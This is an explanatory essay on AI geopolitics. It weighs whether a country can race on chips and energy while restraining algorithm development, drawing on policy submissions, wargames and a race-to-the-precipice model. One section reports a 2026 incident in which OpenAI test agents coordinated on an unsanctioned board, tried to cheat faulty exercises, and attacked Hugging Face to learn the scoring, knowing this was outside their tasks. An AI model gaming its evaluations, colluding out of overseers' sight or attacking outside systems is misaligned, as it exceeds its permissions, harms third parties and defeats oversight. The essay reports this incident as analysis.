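# Whether a country can lead in AI chips and energy without racing to lead in AI algorithms

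## What it takes to build and run AI, and what it means to lead in each part

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and coding agents are computer programs, but they depend on power stations, chip factories and data centres, the large buildings that house networked computers. The United States and China compete in every part of this field, and several smaller economies hold parts that both need. Governments therefore have to decide which parts to compete in.

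In *Maintaining U.S. AI Dominance via Prioritizing Semiconductors, Energy, & Security*, a submission to the US government's AI Action Plan, Gruetzemacher and Harter (2025) treat semiconductors, energy, security and algorithms as "four independent components" of American dominance. They argue that a lead in the first three is easier to keep than a lead in algorithms. The separation view builds on this kind of division and holds that a country should race on chips and energy while restraining the development of algorithms. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, instead describes AI as a single structure. According to NVIDIA's *'Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History'*, he told the World Economic Forum that AI is a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, cloud data centres, models and applications. The every-layer view holds that a country must lead in all five layers together.

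### From power station to user

Claude, the AI system of the American developer Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company has published where some of its computing comes from. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The deal covers more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia processors. That is about 1.4 kilowatts for each processor and the equipment around it, roughly the draw of a small electric heater. The deal gives Anthropic compute, the computing work that building or running AI requires, which analysts count in operations (FLOP) or in the chips available to do it.

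The first requirement is electricity, which many countries can generate, but a data centre needs it at one site by a certain date. In West London, data centres helped to exhaust the local grid's capacity, and some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Worldwide, data centres' electricity demand grew 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, and tight supplies of gas turbines and transformers now slow new sites. Spare generating capacity is therefore an asset. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a survey of the industry by a US research firm, notes that most Chinese coal plants run well under half the time, while Japan and South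 Korea are preparing to make more grid equipment.

Nvidia designs AI chips and has other companies manufacture them. Google and Amazon also design their own, and Anthropic trains and runs Claude on chips from all three. Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. A chip's design largely determines how much computing a country gets from its electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that a server system built on Huawei's Ascend 910C chip needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system to do the same work. Plentiful electricity can partly make up for weaker chips.

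Turning a design into a chip takes up to six months and hundreds of steps. As ASML's *Strategic report* describes the process, a factory lays a film of material on a silicon disc (a wafer), coats it with a light-sensitive layer, projects the circuit pattern onto it, develops the pattern and etches away the excess. It then repeats the cycle for each layer of the chip. The projection step, lithography, limits how small the circuits can be. The smallest feature a machine can print is

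k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ reflects refinements in optics and process. Shorter wavelengths therefore print smaller features. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers need for the most intricate layers of the most advanced chips. Its partner Carl Zeiss SMT, in Germany, helps to develop the optics.

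This kind of lithography is a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Governments exploit chokepoints through export controls, which ban sales of a technology abroad or require a licence for them. Controls on chipmaking equipment make it hard for SMIC, a large Chinese manufacturer, to produce chips more advanced than the "7-nanometre" generation without losing many to defects.

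TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors that the leading American companies design. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon that contains wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The scarcest of these inputs has changed from year to year. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, identifies packaging as the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 and memory after that. The memory shortage became so severe that large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and for the ASML machines those lines require. As shortages shift, a supplier country's bargaining power can rise or fall even if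 its own industry doesn't change.

Finished chips go into data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between processors. The optical fibre in those connections needs germanium, and China controls about 79% of world germanium production. The companies that develop AI often own little of this equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI notes that they split it among frontier AI, cloud services and other internal uses.

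The developer trains the model in a data centre. A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats across an enormous body of text. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can do this well enough to produce a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

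Running the finished model is called inference. When a programmer asks Claude to repair some code, the request goes to a data centre, where processors use the model's parameters to compute the answer and return it one fragment at a time. The programmer sees only the application, in this case a coding tool. Software firms, banks and manufacturers in any country can build applications on a model that someone else trained.

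### Algorithms, models and hardware

Algorithms here are the methods for designing, training and running models, including data preparation and later-stage training. They are easy to confuse with the models they produce. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a technique called Attention Residuals in its model Kimi K3. Rhodium Group reports that the technique made training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% additional compute. Another company could apply the same technique to a different model on its own chips, while Kimi K3 is the file of parameters produced by one particular training process. Researchers call improvement in these methods algorithmic progress and often express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to give the same benefit.

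Hardware, models and algorithms also cross borders in different ways. Chips are physical goods, so customs officers can stop shipments, though smugglers get some through. A developer can keep a model's parameters on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model. Anyone with enough hardware can then download and run the model, and nobody can recall the published file.

Methods spread through papers, conversation between researchers and close study of rivals' products. *Interwoven frontiers*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, doubts that either the United States or China could keep a breakthrough in efficient training secret for long, because AI researchers habitually publish their work. That argument is weaker where companies stop publishing, but rivals can still use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation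 cheaply passes on part of the original model's ability without requiring its parameters or a full account of the methods behind it.

A country can therefore have good algorithms and too few chips to make full use of them. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China was in roughly this position, and that its gap with the United States was mainly due to a shortage of compute.

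### Why the same chips serve several purposes

Training a model, testing a new method and answering a customer all consist largely of multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) can do all three. The processors in Colossus 1, for example, first trained models for Musk's own AI company. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying that training had already moved to a newer site, Colossus 2, before the lease to Anthropic. The older processors now serve a competitor's customers. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* counts this flexibility as a big advantage of GPUs.

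Experiments take up more of this capacity than outsiders tend to assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on all research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. The final runs came to about 10% of the total at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to trials at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins of error, but the pattern held for firms of very different sizes in two countries. An inspector who watched only for very large training runs would therefore miss much of the work that produces better algorithms.

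Inference competes with research for the same machines. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A company that can shift compute from research to inference can usually shift it back.

Specialised chips put some limit on switching a fleet from serving customers to developing models. Google now makes separate processors for training and inference, announced in 2026 by Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat explains that the training chip offers more raw computation and faster links for joining thousands of chips into one machine. The inference chip moves data in and out of memory faster, which shortens the wait for an answer. But he adds that both chips can run various workloads. Training now also includes a good deal of inference, since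 a model learning from its own attempts must first generate them. Specialisation therefore makes switching more expensive, but a determined owner could probably afford it.

### What counts as a lead

Leading in electricity means connecting more power sooner than other countries. In advanced chips, it could mean having the best designs, as the United States does, producing the most, as Taiwan does, or having sole control of a machine that everyone needs to make them, as the Netherlands does. Leadership in data centres is harder to define because a data centre's owner, its users and the site itself may be in different countries. A country can lead in how capable its models are or in how widely they are used. Chinese models trailed the best American ones in performance in 2025 but accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models.

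A lead in algorithms is the hardest to see from outside. A strong new model may reflect better methods, more chips, better data or skilful distillation, and its developer rarely publishes enough for outsiders to tell which of these contributed.

Deployment capacity is often the useful measure for a country as a whole. It is the amount of AI work the country can run at once, given its chips, its electricity and the efficiency of its models. Better algorithms increase this capacity without new power stations.

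### Three meanings of "separately"

When strategists argue over whether a country can pursue hardware and algorithms separately, they may have any of three questions in mind.

The technical question is whether chips can advance without algorithms, or algorithms without chips. Over a short period, they clearly can. A faster chip runs last year's model more cheaply, and a technique like Attention Residuals gets more from the chips a company already has. Over a longer period, each depends on the other. Researchers need compute to find out which methods work, and Google sized the memory on its inference chip to fit the working data of current reasoning models. Measuring how much compute algorithmic progress uses, and how much AI helps with chip design, can settle how closely the two are connected.

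Even if the technology allowed a country to advance hardware without advancing algorithms, government policy might not be able to keep the two apart. Officials can subsidise a factory or approve a power line, but to restrain algorithms they would have to control research done in code, often inside the data centres they are promoting. Acting on a finished model is easier. In 2026 an export-control measure led Anthropic to shut off its model Fable 5 for all users within days of launch, but withdrawing a product leaves the methods behind it intact. Restraint could also leave a hardware overhang, a build-up of computing capacity that its owners could later turn to frontier training all at once. The relevant evidence is the record of export controls and international agreements, along with the technical means of checking what chips are doing.

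The remaining question is what a country gains, economically and militarily, from leading in a given part. ASML sold €32.7 billion of equipment and services in 2025 without a frontier model of its own, so a position in hardware can be worth a great deal. But the company also spent €1.3 billion that year on about 11% of Mistral, a French model developer, hoping to improve its own products. Lacking a frontier model may do the most harm to a country's security. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and Rhodium Group points out that Chinese organisations cannot repair the flaws it finds until Chinese models catch up. AI chips also lose value quickly, as Marciniak observes, so a country that buys them must earn its return within a few years. Evidence on revenues, military and cyber uses, and the terms of access to foreign models is relevant to this question.

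The answer to one of these questions can be yes even if the answers to the others are no. For example, a country might make large profits from chips and energy and still be unable to stop its own companies from racing to lead in algorithms.

In late 2026, a government has to choose how much money, land and electricity to commit to hardware, much of which will take years to build. It also has to choose whether the laboratories using that hardware should move as fast as they can or adopt pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The United States and China make this choice with frontier developers under their own jurisdiction. For the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, the choice is whether it is enough to have a machine, a memory chip or a factory that both powers need, or whether to pay for capable models as well.

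## The case for racing on chips and energy while holding back on algorithms

Ross Gruetzemacher and Pierre Harter make the fullest case for treating chips and energy separately from algorithms in their submission to the AI Action Plan. They want the United States to win "at all costs" in semiconductors, energy and security, but to be "cautious and restrained" about algorithms. Gruetzemacher teaches business analytics at Wichita State University and has spent years running simulated AI races. Harter works there on research and industry engagement.

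### From a hardware lead to an agreement

The argument is that a country can expect to stay ahead in chips, power and security by investing more in them, because they rest on established technologies. Algorithms depend on talented people, and China produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States. Gruetzemacher and Harter write that whoever leads in algorithms, "the lead will always be slim". They took the unexpectedly strong R1 model, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign of this.

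Gruetzemacher and Harter separate developing algorithms from deploying them. Suppose one country has a model that completes 95% of the office tasks it attempts, and enough chips and electricity to attempt a million tasks a day. Another country's model completes only 90%, but the country can attempt ten million. The second country completes nine million tasks a day, compared with 950,000 for the first. Gruetzemacher and Harter expect AI chips to become a means of production that replaces white-collar labour, and they say only access to chips and energy will limit the value AI can create. On that view, slightly better algorithms are worth little to a country that lacks the chips and energy to deploy them.

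This holds for work where a nearly-best model is good enough, which probably includes most office work. The argument is much weaker where the side with a slightly better model gets all the benefit. If one side's model can find a flaw in a banking system and the other side's cannot, running ten times as many copies of the weaker model may not help.

They apply the same distinction to export controls. They concede it will be hard to keep Chinese firms from getting enough compute to train competitive models, or even the leading ones. But they think strictly enforced controls on the whole semiconductor supply chain could keep China far behind in deployment. This is plausible because a developer can train a model in one place with a limited stock of chips, while serving a whole economy takes far more. Smuggling might supply enough chips for the training run but far fewer than the economy needs.

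Gruetzemacher and Harter's last step is to argue that a country with a large lead in deployment would be in a strong position to negotiate international agreements on careful development. They believe only such agreements can contain the two kinds of danger they see in an AI race: accidents and misuse, which come from the technology itself, and conflict between countries that try to sabotage each other's projects. They think threats to attack a rival's AI projects might also be necessary as a deterrent, but the lead in deployment would be the "carrot". They do not specify what China would receive, though access to chips or to American computing services is the obvious candidate.

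The case for holding back on algorithms assumes that coming first brings no decisive advantage. Many people in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any task better than a person, and some think the first country to build it could dominate the rest. Gruetzemacher and Harter call the arguments for this winner-take-all outcome "tenuous", partly because nobody has agreed on a definition of AGI that would mark the finish line. If they are wrong, a slim lead in algorithms at the right moment could matter more than any number of data centres. Whether coming first would be decisive is probably their deepest disagreement with people who want to race in everything.

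### What the government would do

Gruetzemacher and Harter propose large investments, tax incentives and deregulation for semiconductors. They would also consider invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. For energy, they would expand fossil fuels, renewables and nuclear power together and reopen closed reactors, even if only briefly. They justify the public spending partly by arguing that household bills will rise sharply if data centres grow faster than the power supply.

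Their security programme, AI Security, Evaluation, and Control (AI-SEC), addresses three dangers. Security measures would protect AI systems and critical infrastructure from hostile states, evaluation would address misuse, and control would address accidents. They compare the effort needed on cybersecurity to American industrial production in the Second World War. They note that Anthropic's submission to the Action Plan covered similar material on chips, energy and security but left out algorithmic progress, and that AI firms have an interest in deregulation.

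The restraint on algorithms would come mainly through public-private partnerships. The president would set a risk threshold, and once AI crossed it, the government would begin helping to manage frontier development, perhaps in stages. A federal agency and the Department of Defense would work with one laboratory or a consortium. Gruetzemacher and Harter compare AI to nuclear weapons, which no nuclear state leaves to private firms. They think a single government project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be safer than a race among half a dozen companies, but they prefer partnerships for now because investors and firms need to be rewarded. Partial nationalisation would remain an option if regulation failed.

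These changes would greatly alter who controls AI development but would do much less to determine its speed. The proposal sets no limit on training runs and does not require any line of research to stop. Its threshold is meant to let innovation continue until the risk becomes serious. A government could adopt the whole programme and still see algorithmic progress continue at close to its present speed for some time.

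Gruetzemacher and Harter admit that their strategy is neither detailed nor comprehensive and is "not ready for implementation as policy". They also advise the president not to follow any single submission, including theirs, and to commission official wargames first.

### What simulated races can show

The proposal accepts that the United States might fall behind in algorithms. That is worth accepting only if racing in them is dangerous, and much of its authors' confidence that it is comes from a game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions, totaling almost 200 hours, of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that three of the paper's authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

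Four teams take part, usually representing the governments of the United States and China and a large technology company from each country. On every turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the available technologies. Teams make these choices before seeing what the others have done, and may keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens and updates each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research advances through four levels towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

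When research was public in the games, the companies almost always raced. Those aiming for the most advanced systems tended to neglect safety until the last moment or try to make governments pay for it. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. More than one team often reached the top level on the final turn, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, but military conflict never improved the outcome.

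This supports two of the separation view's claims, that leads are slim and that chasing them is dangerous. The facilitators also noticed that building up military strength could be less destabilising than building up cyber strength, perhaps because other teams could see the military build-up happening. By analogy, rivals might tolerate a contest in power stations and chip factories more easily than one in secret research, although the games did not test this.

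The same sessions are less encouraging about agreements. Only a few produced a deal to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and defections from those deals were common. When the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, usually at least one party with substantial research resources said it would not. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification. Some games also went better because the players paused before the final level, which the facilitators describe as perhaps less realistic. The sessions do not show that a lead in hardware made a deal easier to reach or more likely to last.

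The submission makes a stronger claim about partnerships than the article does. In the submission, Gruetzemacher and Harter write that wargames suggest public-private partnerships are "very effective" at managing catastrophic risk. In the article, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that cooperation was hard and that players usually achieved it only through partnerships or nationalisation, often late in the game. They recommend that governments study such measures early.

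The exercise has limits as evidence. Its designers built it so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so the rules partly explain how often races occurred. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, which describes a later session in Paris, says the designers' belief in fast and dangerous AI is "baked into the game's rules". The same three people helped to design the game, ran it and supplied the reflections in the article, and they had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, educated Europeans and Americans, many of whom worked on AI or were training to. They were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones.

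The games therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a race or a war is. The facilitators also didn't compare sessions with and without a hardware-first strategy, which is the kind of comparison needed to test the separation view. The games offer little evidence about countries such as the Netherlands or Taiwan, because in early trials, teams that neither had advanced AI research nor governed those who did had few actions available and hardly affected the result. The sessions do show various ways in which sensible people, given these incentives, persuaded themselves to make dangerous choices.

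### Why a slim lead encourages risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) raises a similar worry with a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

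A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. On the other side of the ledger, with n equally placed teams it already wins one race in n, and each of those victories has now become riskier by ε. The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

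s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The formula applies when μ is smaller than e × n. Above that point, every team takes full precautions.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams each settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. No team wants a disaster, and each is responding sensibly to the others.

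Knowing who is ahead makes the race more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions, and the risk is 90%. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.6, the risk would fall to 40%. The table below gives the average risk over all possible leads, with μ equal to 1.

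| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

If leads in algorithms are slim, and if Washington and Beijing each see the other's victory as a disaster, the model gives a clear reason to fear the race. It also supports some of the separation view's remedies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging laboratories into a partnership, which reduces the number of teams, and making agreements between countries, which may reduce enmity.

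But the numbers depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. With two teams, full enmity and no information, raising μ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50% to zero, because skill then matters much more than cutting corners. Nobody knows μ for real laboratories. The model also assumes a single finish line and one winner. Gruetzemacher and Harter reject that picture when they say that the United States could accept coming second. The two positions are compatible only if the prize is doubtful but the racers believe in it anyway. That may well describe the present, since belief in a decisive prize is enough to make a laboratory or a government hurry.

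### An accident during testing

The risk from the technology itself is no longer confined to models and games. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI allowed to examine the records, gives its account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

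OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during cybersecurity exercises, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received exercises that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignments.

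The investigation was limited to three people, who spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text. METR says it marked any removals that mattered to its conclusions.

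The incident is good evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its systems during a test, even when no enemy is involved and no one intends harm. It is weaker evidence against racing, because METR did not examine whether competitive pressure had led OpenAI to take fewer precautions, and a slower developer might have made the same mistakes.

It also raises a difficulty for the separation view, which cannot simply count hardware as the safe part of the race. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, and the agents that cooperated reached results that none of them could have reached alone. Running so many at once takes chips and electricity, so a country that greatly expands its deployment capacity also increases the scale on which such an accident can happen, even if its algorithms do not improve.

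### What caution would cost

Opponents of restraint answer that any delay helps China. TIME reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned in 2025 that China would win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulation. The writer Scott Alexander tries to quantify this risk in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025).

Alexander starts from an American lead of about ten to one in total compute, which he estimates is worth one or two years of progress. The main safety laws he considers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. Two non-profits already run such tests on public models, and he estimates their annual budgets at $5 million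 and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. The next generation of models might cost $25 billion or more to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost.

People who worked at AI laboratories told him that the true figure would be about ten times higher, or 1% of training costs, once staff time, complexity and delay were counted. He adds another 1% for rules that safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and ways to verify where chips are. With these costs, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as its rival's best could train one about 9.8 times as large (10 divided by 1.02).

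Chip policy matters far more on the same scale. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, for the compute that each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and large American sales of advanced chips to China could reduce it to about 2. These forecasts date from 2025, but a change of several hundred per cent is so much larger than one of 2% that the comparison would hold even if they were far off. This supports the hardware half of the separation view, because it suggests that a government worried about its position would do better to protect its lead in chips than to fight over safety tests.

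Alexander acknowledges that his estimate of the burden could be ten times too low. A 10% increase in training costs would still leave a lead of about 9.1x. Ten rules that each added that much would double the cost and cut the lead to 5x, which he agrees might begin to matter in a close race.

The calculation supports modest regulation but not a halt to work on algorithms. Alexander does not claim otherwise, and he says that most people who want a pause want China to pause as well. A safety test adds a roughly fixed amount to each training run, whereas a country that halts loses more of its lead every month that a rival keeps working. If a tenfold lead in compute is worth one or two years, a two-year halt by one side would use up all of it.

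His account of Chinese strategy also complicates the claim that only chips and energy limit what AI can earn. He thinks China accepts being somewhat behind in models and intends to make up for it by putting them to work faster in factories, robots and drones. If he is right, deployment takes more than capacity, and a country can have the most chips and electricity and still fall behind in finding uses for them.

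### When only one side holds back

The most serious weakness in the separation view is that it restrains only one country. The claim that leads in algorithms stay slim comes from a period when both sides were improving their algorithms as fast as they could, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if one slowed down. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute would match the rival's deployment capacity in a little over three years, provided the rival made no improvements of its own.

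The restrained country could adopt its rival's methods as they became known, which might keep the rival's lead small with little effort. But this would not slow the rival down. The frontier would keep moving, and the next serious accident would be more likely to happen in a Chinese laboratory than an American one. Because the risk crosses borders, that change in location would offer little protection.

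Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that binds itself to full safety while its rival remains free to choose, but the result can be calculated from their assumptions. There are again two teams, with μ and e equal to 1 and no knowledge of capabilities. One publicly commits to s = 1. The other wins with probability 1 − s²/2, where s is its own safety level, and does best by choosing s at about 0.82. It is more careful than before because its opponent is now slower. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%.

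The unrestrained team now wins two races out of three, but the restrained team's chance of a safe victory still rises from 25% to 33%, because its wins no longer end in disaster. So one-sided restraint isn't necessarily foolish, even for a team that regards defeat as catastrophic. But this works only if the rival believes the promise. If the rival ignores it and keeps its safety at 0.5, the risk falls only to 44%, and the careful team wins one race in eight. The careful team would also be tempted to break its promise as soon as the rival relaxed.

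An extra 0.5 of capability, which a large hardware lead might provide, raises the restrained team's chance of winning from a third to a half. But the rival responds by cutting its safety from 0.82 to 0.5, which brings the risk of disaster back up to 25%. That is still half the risk of the unrestrained race, but it suggests that a country cannot assume its hardware lead will make the other side more careful, because an opponent that feels it is falling behind may take more risks.

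These results make the proposal easier to defend as a sequence of steps than as a standing policy. The United States could adopt modest safety rules at once, because its lead in compute more than offsets the resulting disadvantage, and make any deeper restraint conditional on China doing the same. This is a fair reading of what Gruetzemacher and Harter want, since they say international agreements are necessary. The plan then depends on whether the United States can use a hardware lead to bring China into negotiations.

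One reason for doubt is that the controls that protect the lead are themselves a source of conflict. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American chip restrictions have blocked progress towards international safety rules, which cannot work without China. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American firms were close to AGI on chips made there. In the Paris session of Intelligence Rising, the American team stopped all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, the moderator, told the players that this had raised the odds of an invasion, although his own proposal recommends "rigorously enforced" controls.

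Neither piece of evidence is strong. The invasion odds were a facilitator's judgement, and in the 43 earlier games Taiwan came up often but seldom decided the outcome. The Cairo Review infers Beijing's likely reactions without much direct evidence. It also reports that China presented a new network of AI safety organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025, more than two years after the first sweeping American controls, so the controls had not ended all contact on safety. Still, if the United States offered to relax its controls in return for lasting restraint, the next administration could reimpose them, so China would have good reason to keep building its own chips whatever it signed.

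Another problem is that Gruetzemacher and Harter want policies that constrain America's "international partners" as well as its adversaries, but America's position in hardware depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. According to The Cairo Review, the controls had already drawn the Netherlands and Japan into the dispute against their will, and both were still resisting parts of them in 2025. Those governments can weaken an American lead by enforcing its rules half-heartedly, and treating them as competitors gives them a motive to do so.

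## The case for leading in every part at once

On hardware, the every-layer view and the separation view mostly agree. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls on the government to connect data centres to power faster, support new nuclear plants and bring advanced chipmaking home. Gruetzemacher and Harter want much the same. But the CSIS report says the United States should "put meaningful distance between itself and competitors" in frontier models as well as in data centres, chips and energy.

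The US government has aimed to lead in every part at once since July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) commits the country to having "the most powerful AI systems in the world", building the factories and power stations behind them, and getting other countries to adopt the results. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress in April 2025 that China was investing to dominate both AI and energy, and wrote in his testimony, quoted by ZNetwork, "We are in a race, and we must win." Benson Pham, a recent politics graduate, calls AGI "a matter of supreme national interest" in an essay in the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* and argues that whoever builds the infrastructure first "sets the terms of the century that follows".

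Four arguments support this position. Both sides want a country to have plenty of chips and power, so each argument is relevant to the dispute only if it shows that such a country also needs to be first in AI models.

### A weak layer holds back the rest

In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026) calls energy "the binding constraint on how much intelligence the system can produce". The CSIS researchers estimate that by 2030 data centre expansion will require 80 to 160 million advanced chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents) and 40 to 90 gigawatts of new power, or about half a kilowatt per chip. A country with 160 million chips but only 40 gigawatts could therefore run about half of them, and the money it spent on the rest would be wasted.

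The American grid has almost no spare capacity, according to CSIS, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of generation. CSIS's estimates date from early 2025 and treat demand for AI as nearly unlimited. OpenAI, which stands to gain from faster grid connections, helped fund the research.

China has the opposite problem. Rhodium Group projects that in 2030 it will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres using American hardware, more than twice the US figure. With Huawei's less efficient chips, the same electricity would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centres using American hardware. Even that assumes China can make enough chips. Rhodium Group's estimates of Huawei's possible output in 2027 range from 1.2 million AI chips to just over 6 million, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep it below either figure. By comparison,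 Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

The argument is sound for chips and energy but much weaker for models. American firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by ten to one in 2025, yet the best Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only three to fourteen months since 2023. A lack of compute does hold Chinese laboratories back, according to Brookings, but efficient methods, distillation and rented foreign servers have kept the gap in models far smaller than the gap in hardware.

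A country whose models are six months behind can still keep every chip busy, though one with very poor models would waste its data centres. The Action Plan itself identifies slow adoption by large organisations, especially in fields such as health care, as another limit on the benefits of AI. A better algorithm would do little to reduce a hospital's distrust of the technology or its uncertainty about the rules.

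### Designing chips and models together

Huang writes that "every layer reinforces the others." Nvidia has spent about 20 years building CUDA, the software through which programmers use its chips, along with libraries of algorithms for fields from robotics to medicine. Demand at one layer also raises demand at the layers below it. Huang says, for example, that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 increased the demand for chips and energy.

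Google designs processors and trains frontier models, and it is probably the best evidence that the two kinds of work belong together. But Nvidia's business suggests that they don't have to happen in the same company or country. In CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of a public interview, Huang explains that Nvidia works with every maker of self-driving cars without building a car. Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips, and the AI model R1 came from China. A chip designer still needs close contact with the people who write the most demanding software.

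Restraint could threaten that contact. If American laboratories slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the developers who best understand what future chips should do might be in China, where export controls make it hard for American designers to work with them. Huang already makes a similar complaint. He says half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that, with Nvidia shut out of their market, they will build every layer themselves and export the result. He has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, but his reasoning is plausible. This is a real drawback of one-sided restraint, and how serious it is depends on how much chip design gains from early knowledge of new algorithms.

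### What a decisive advantage would require

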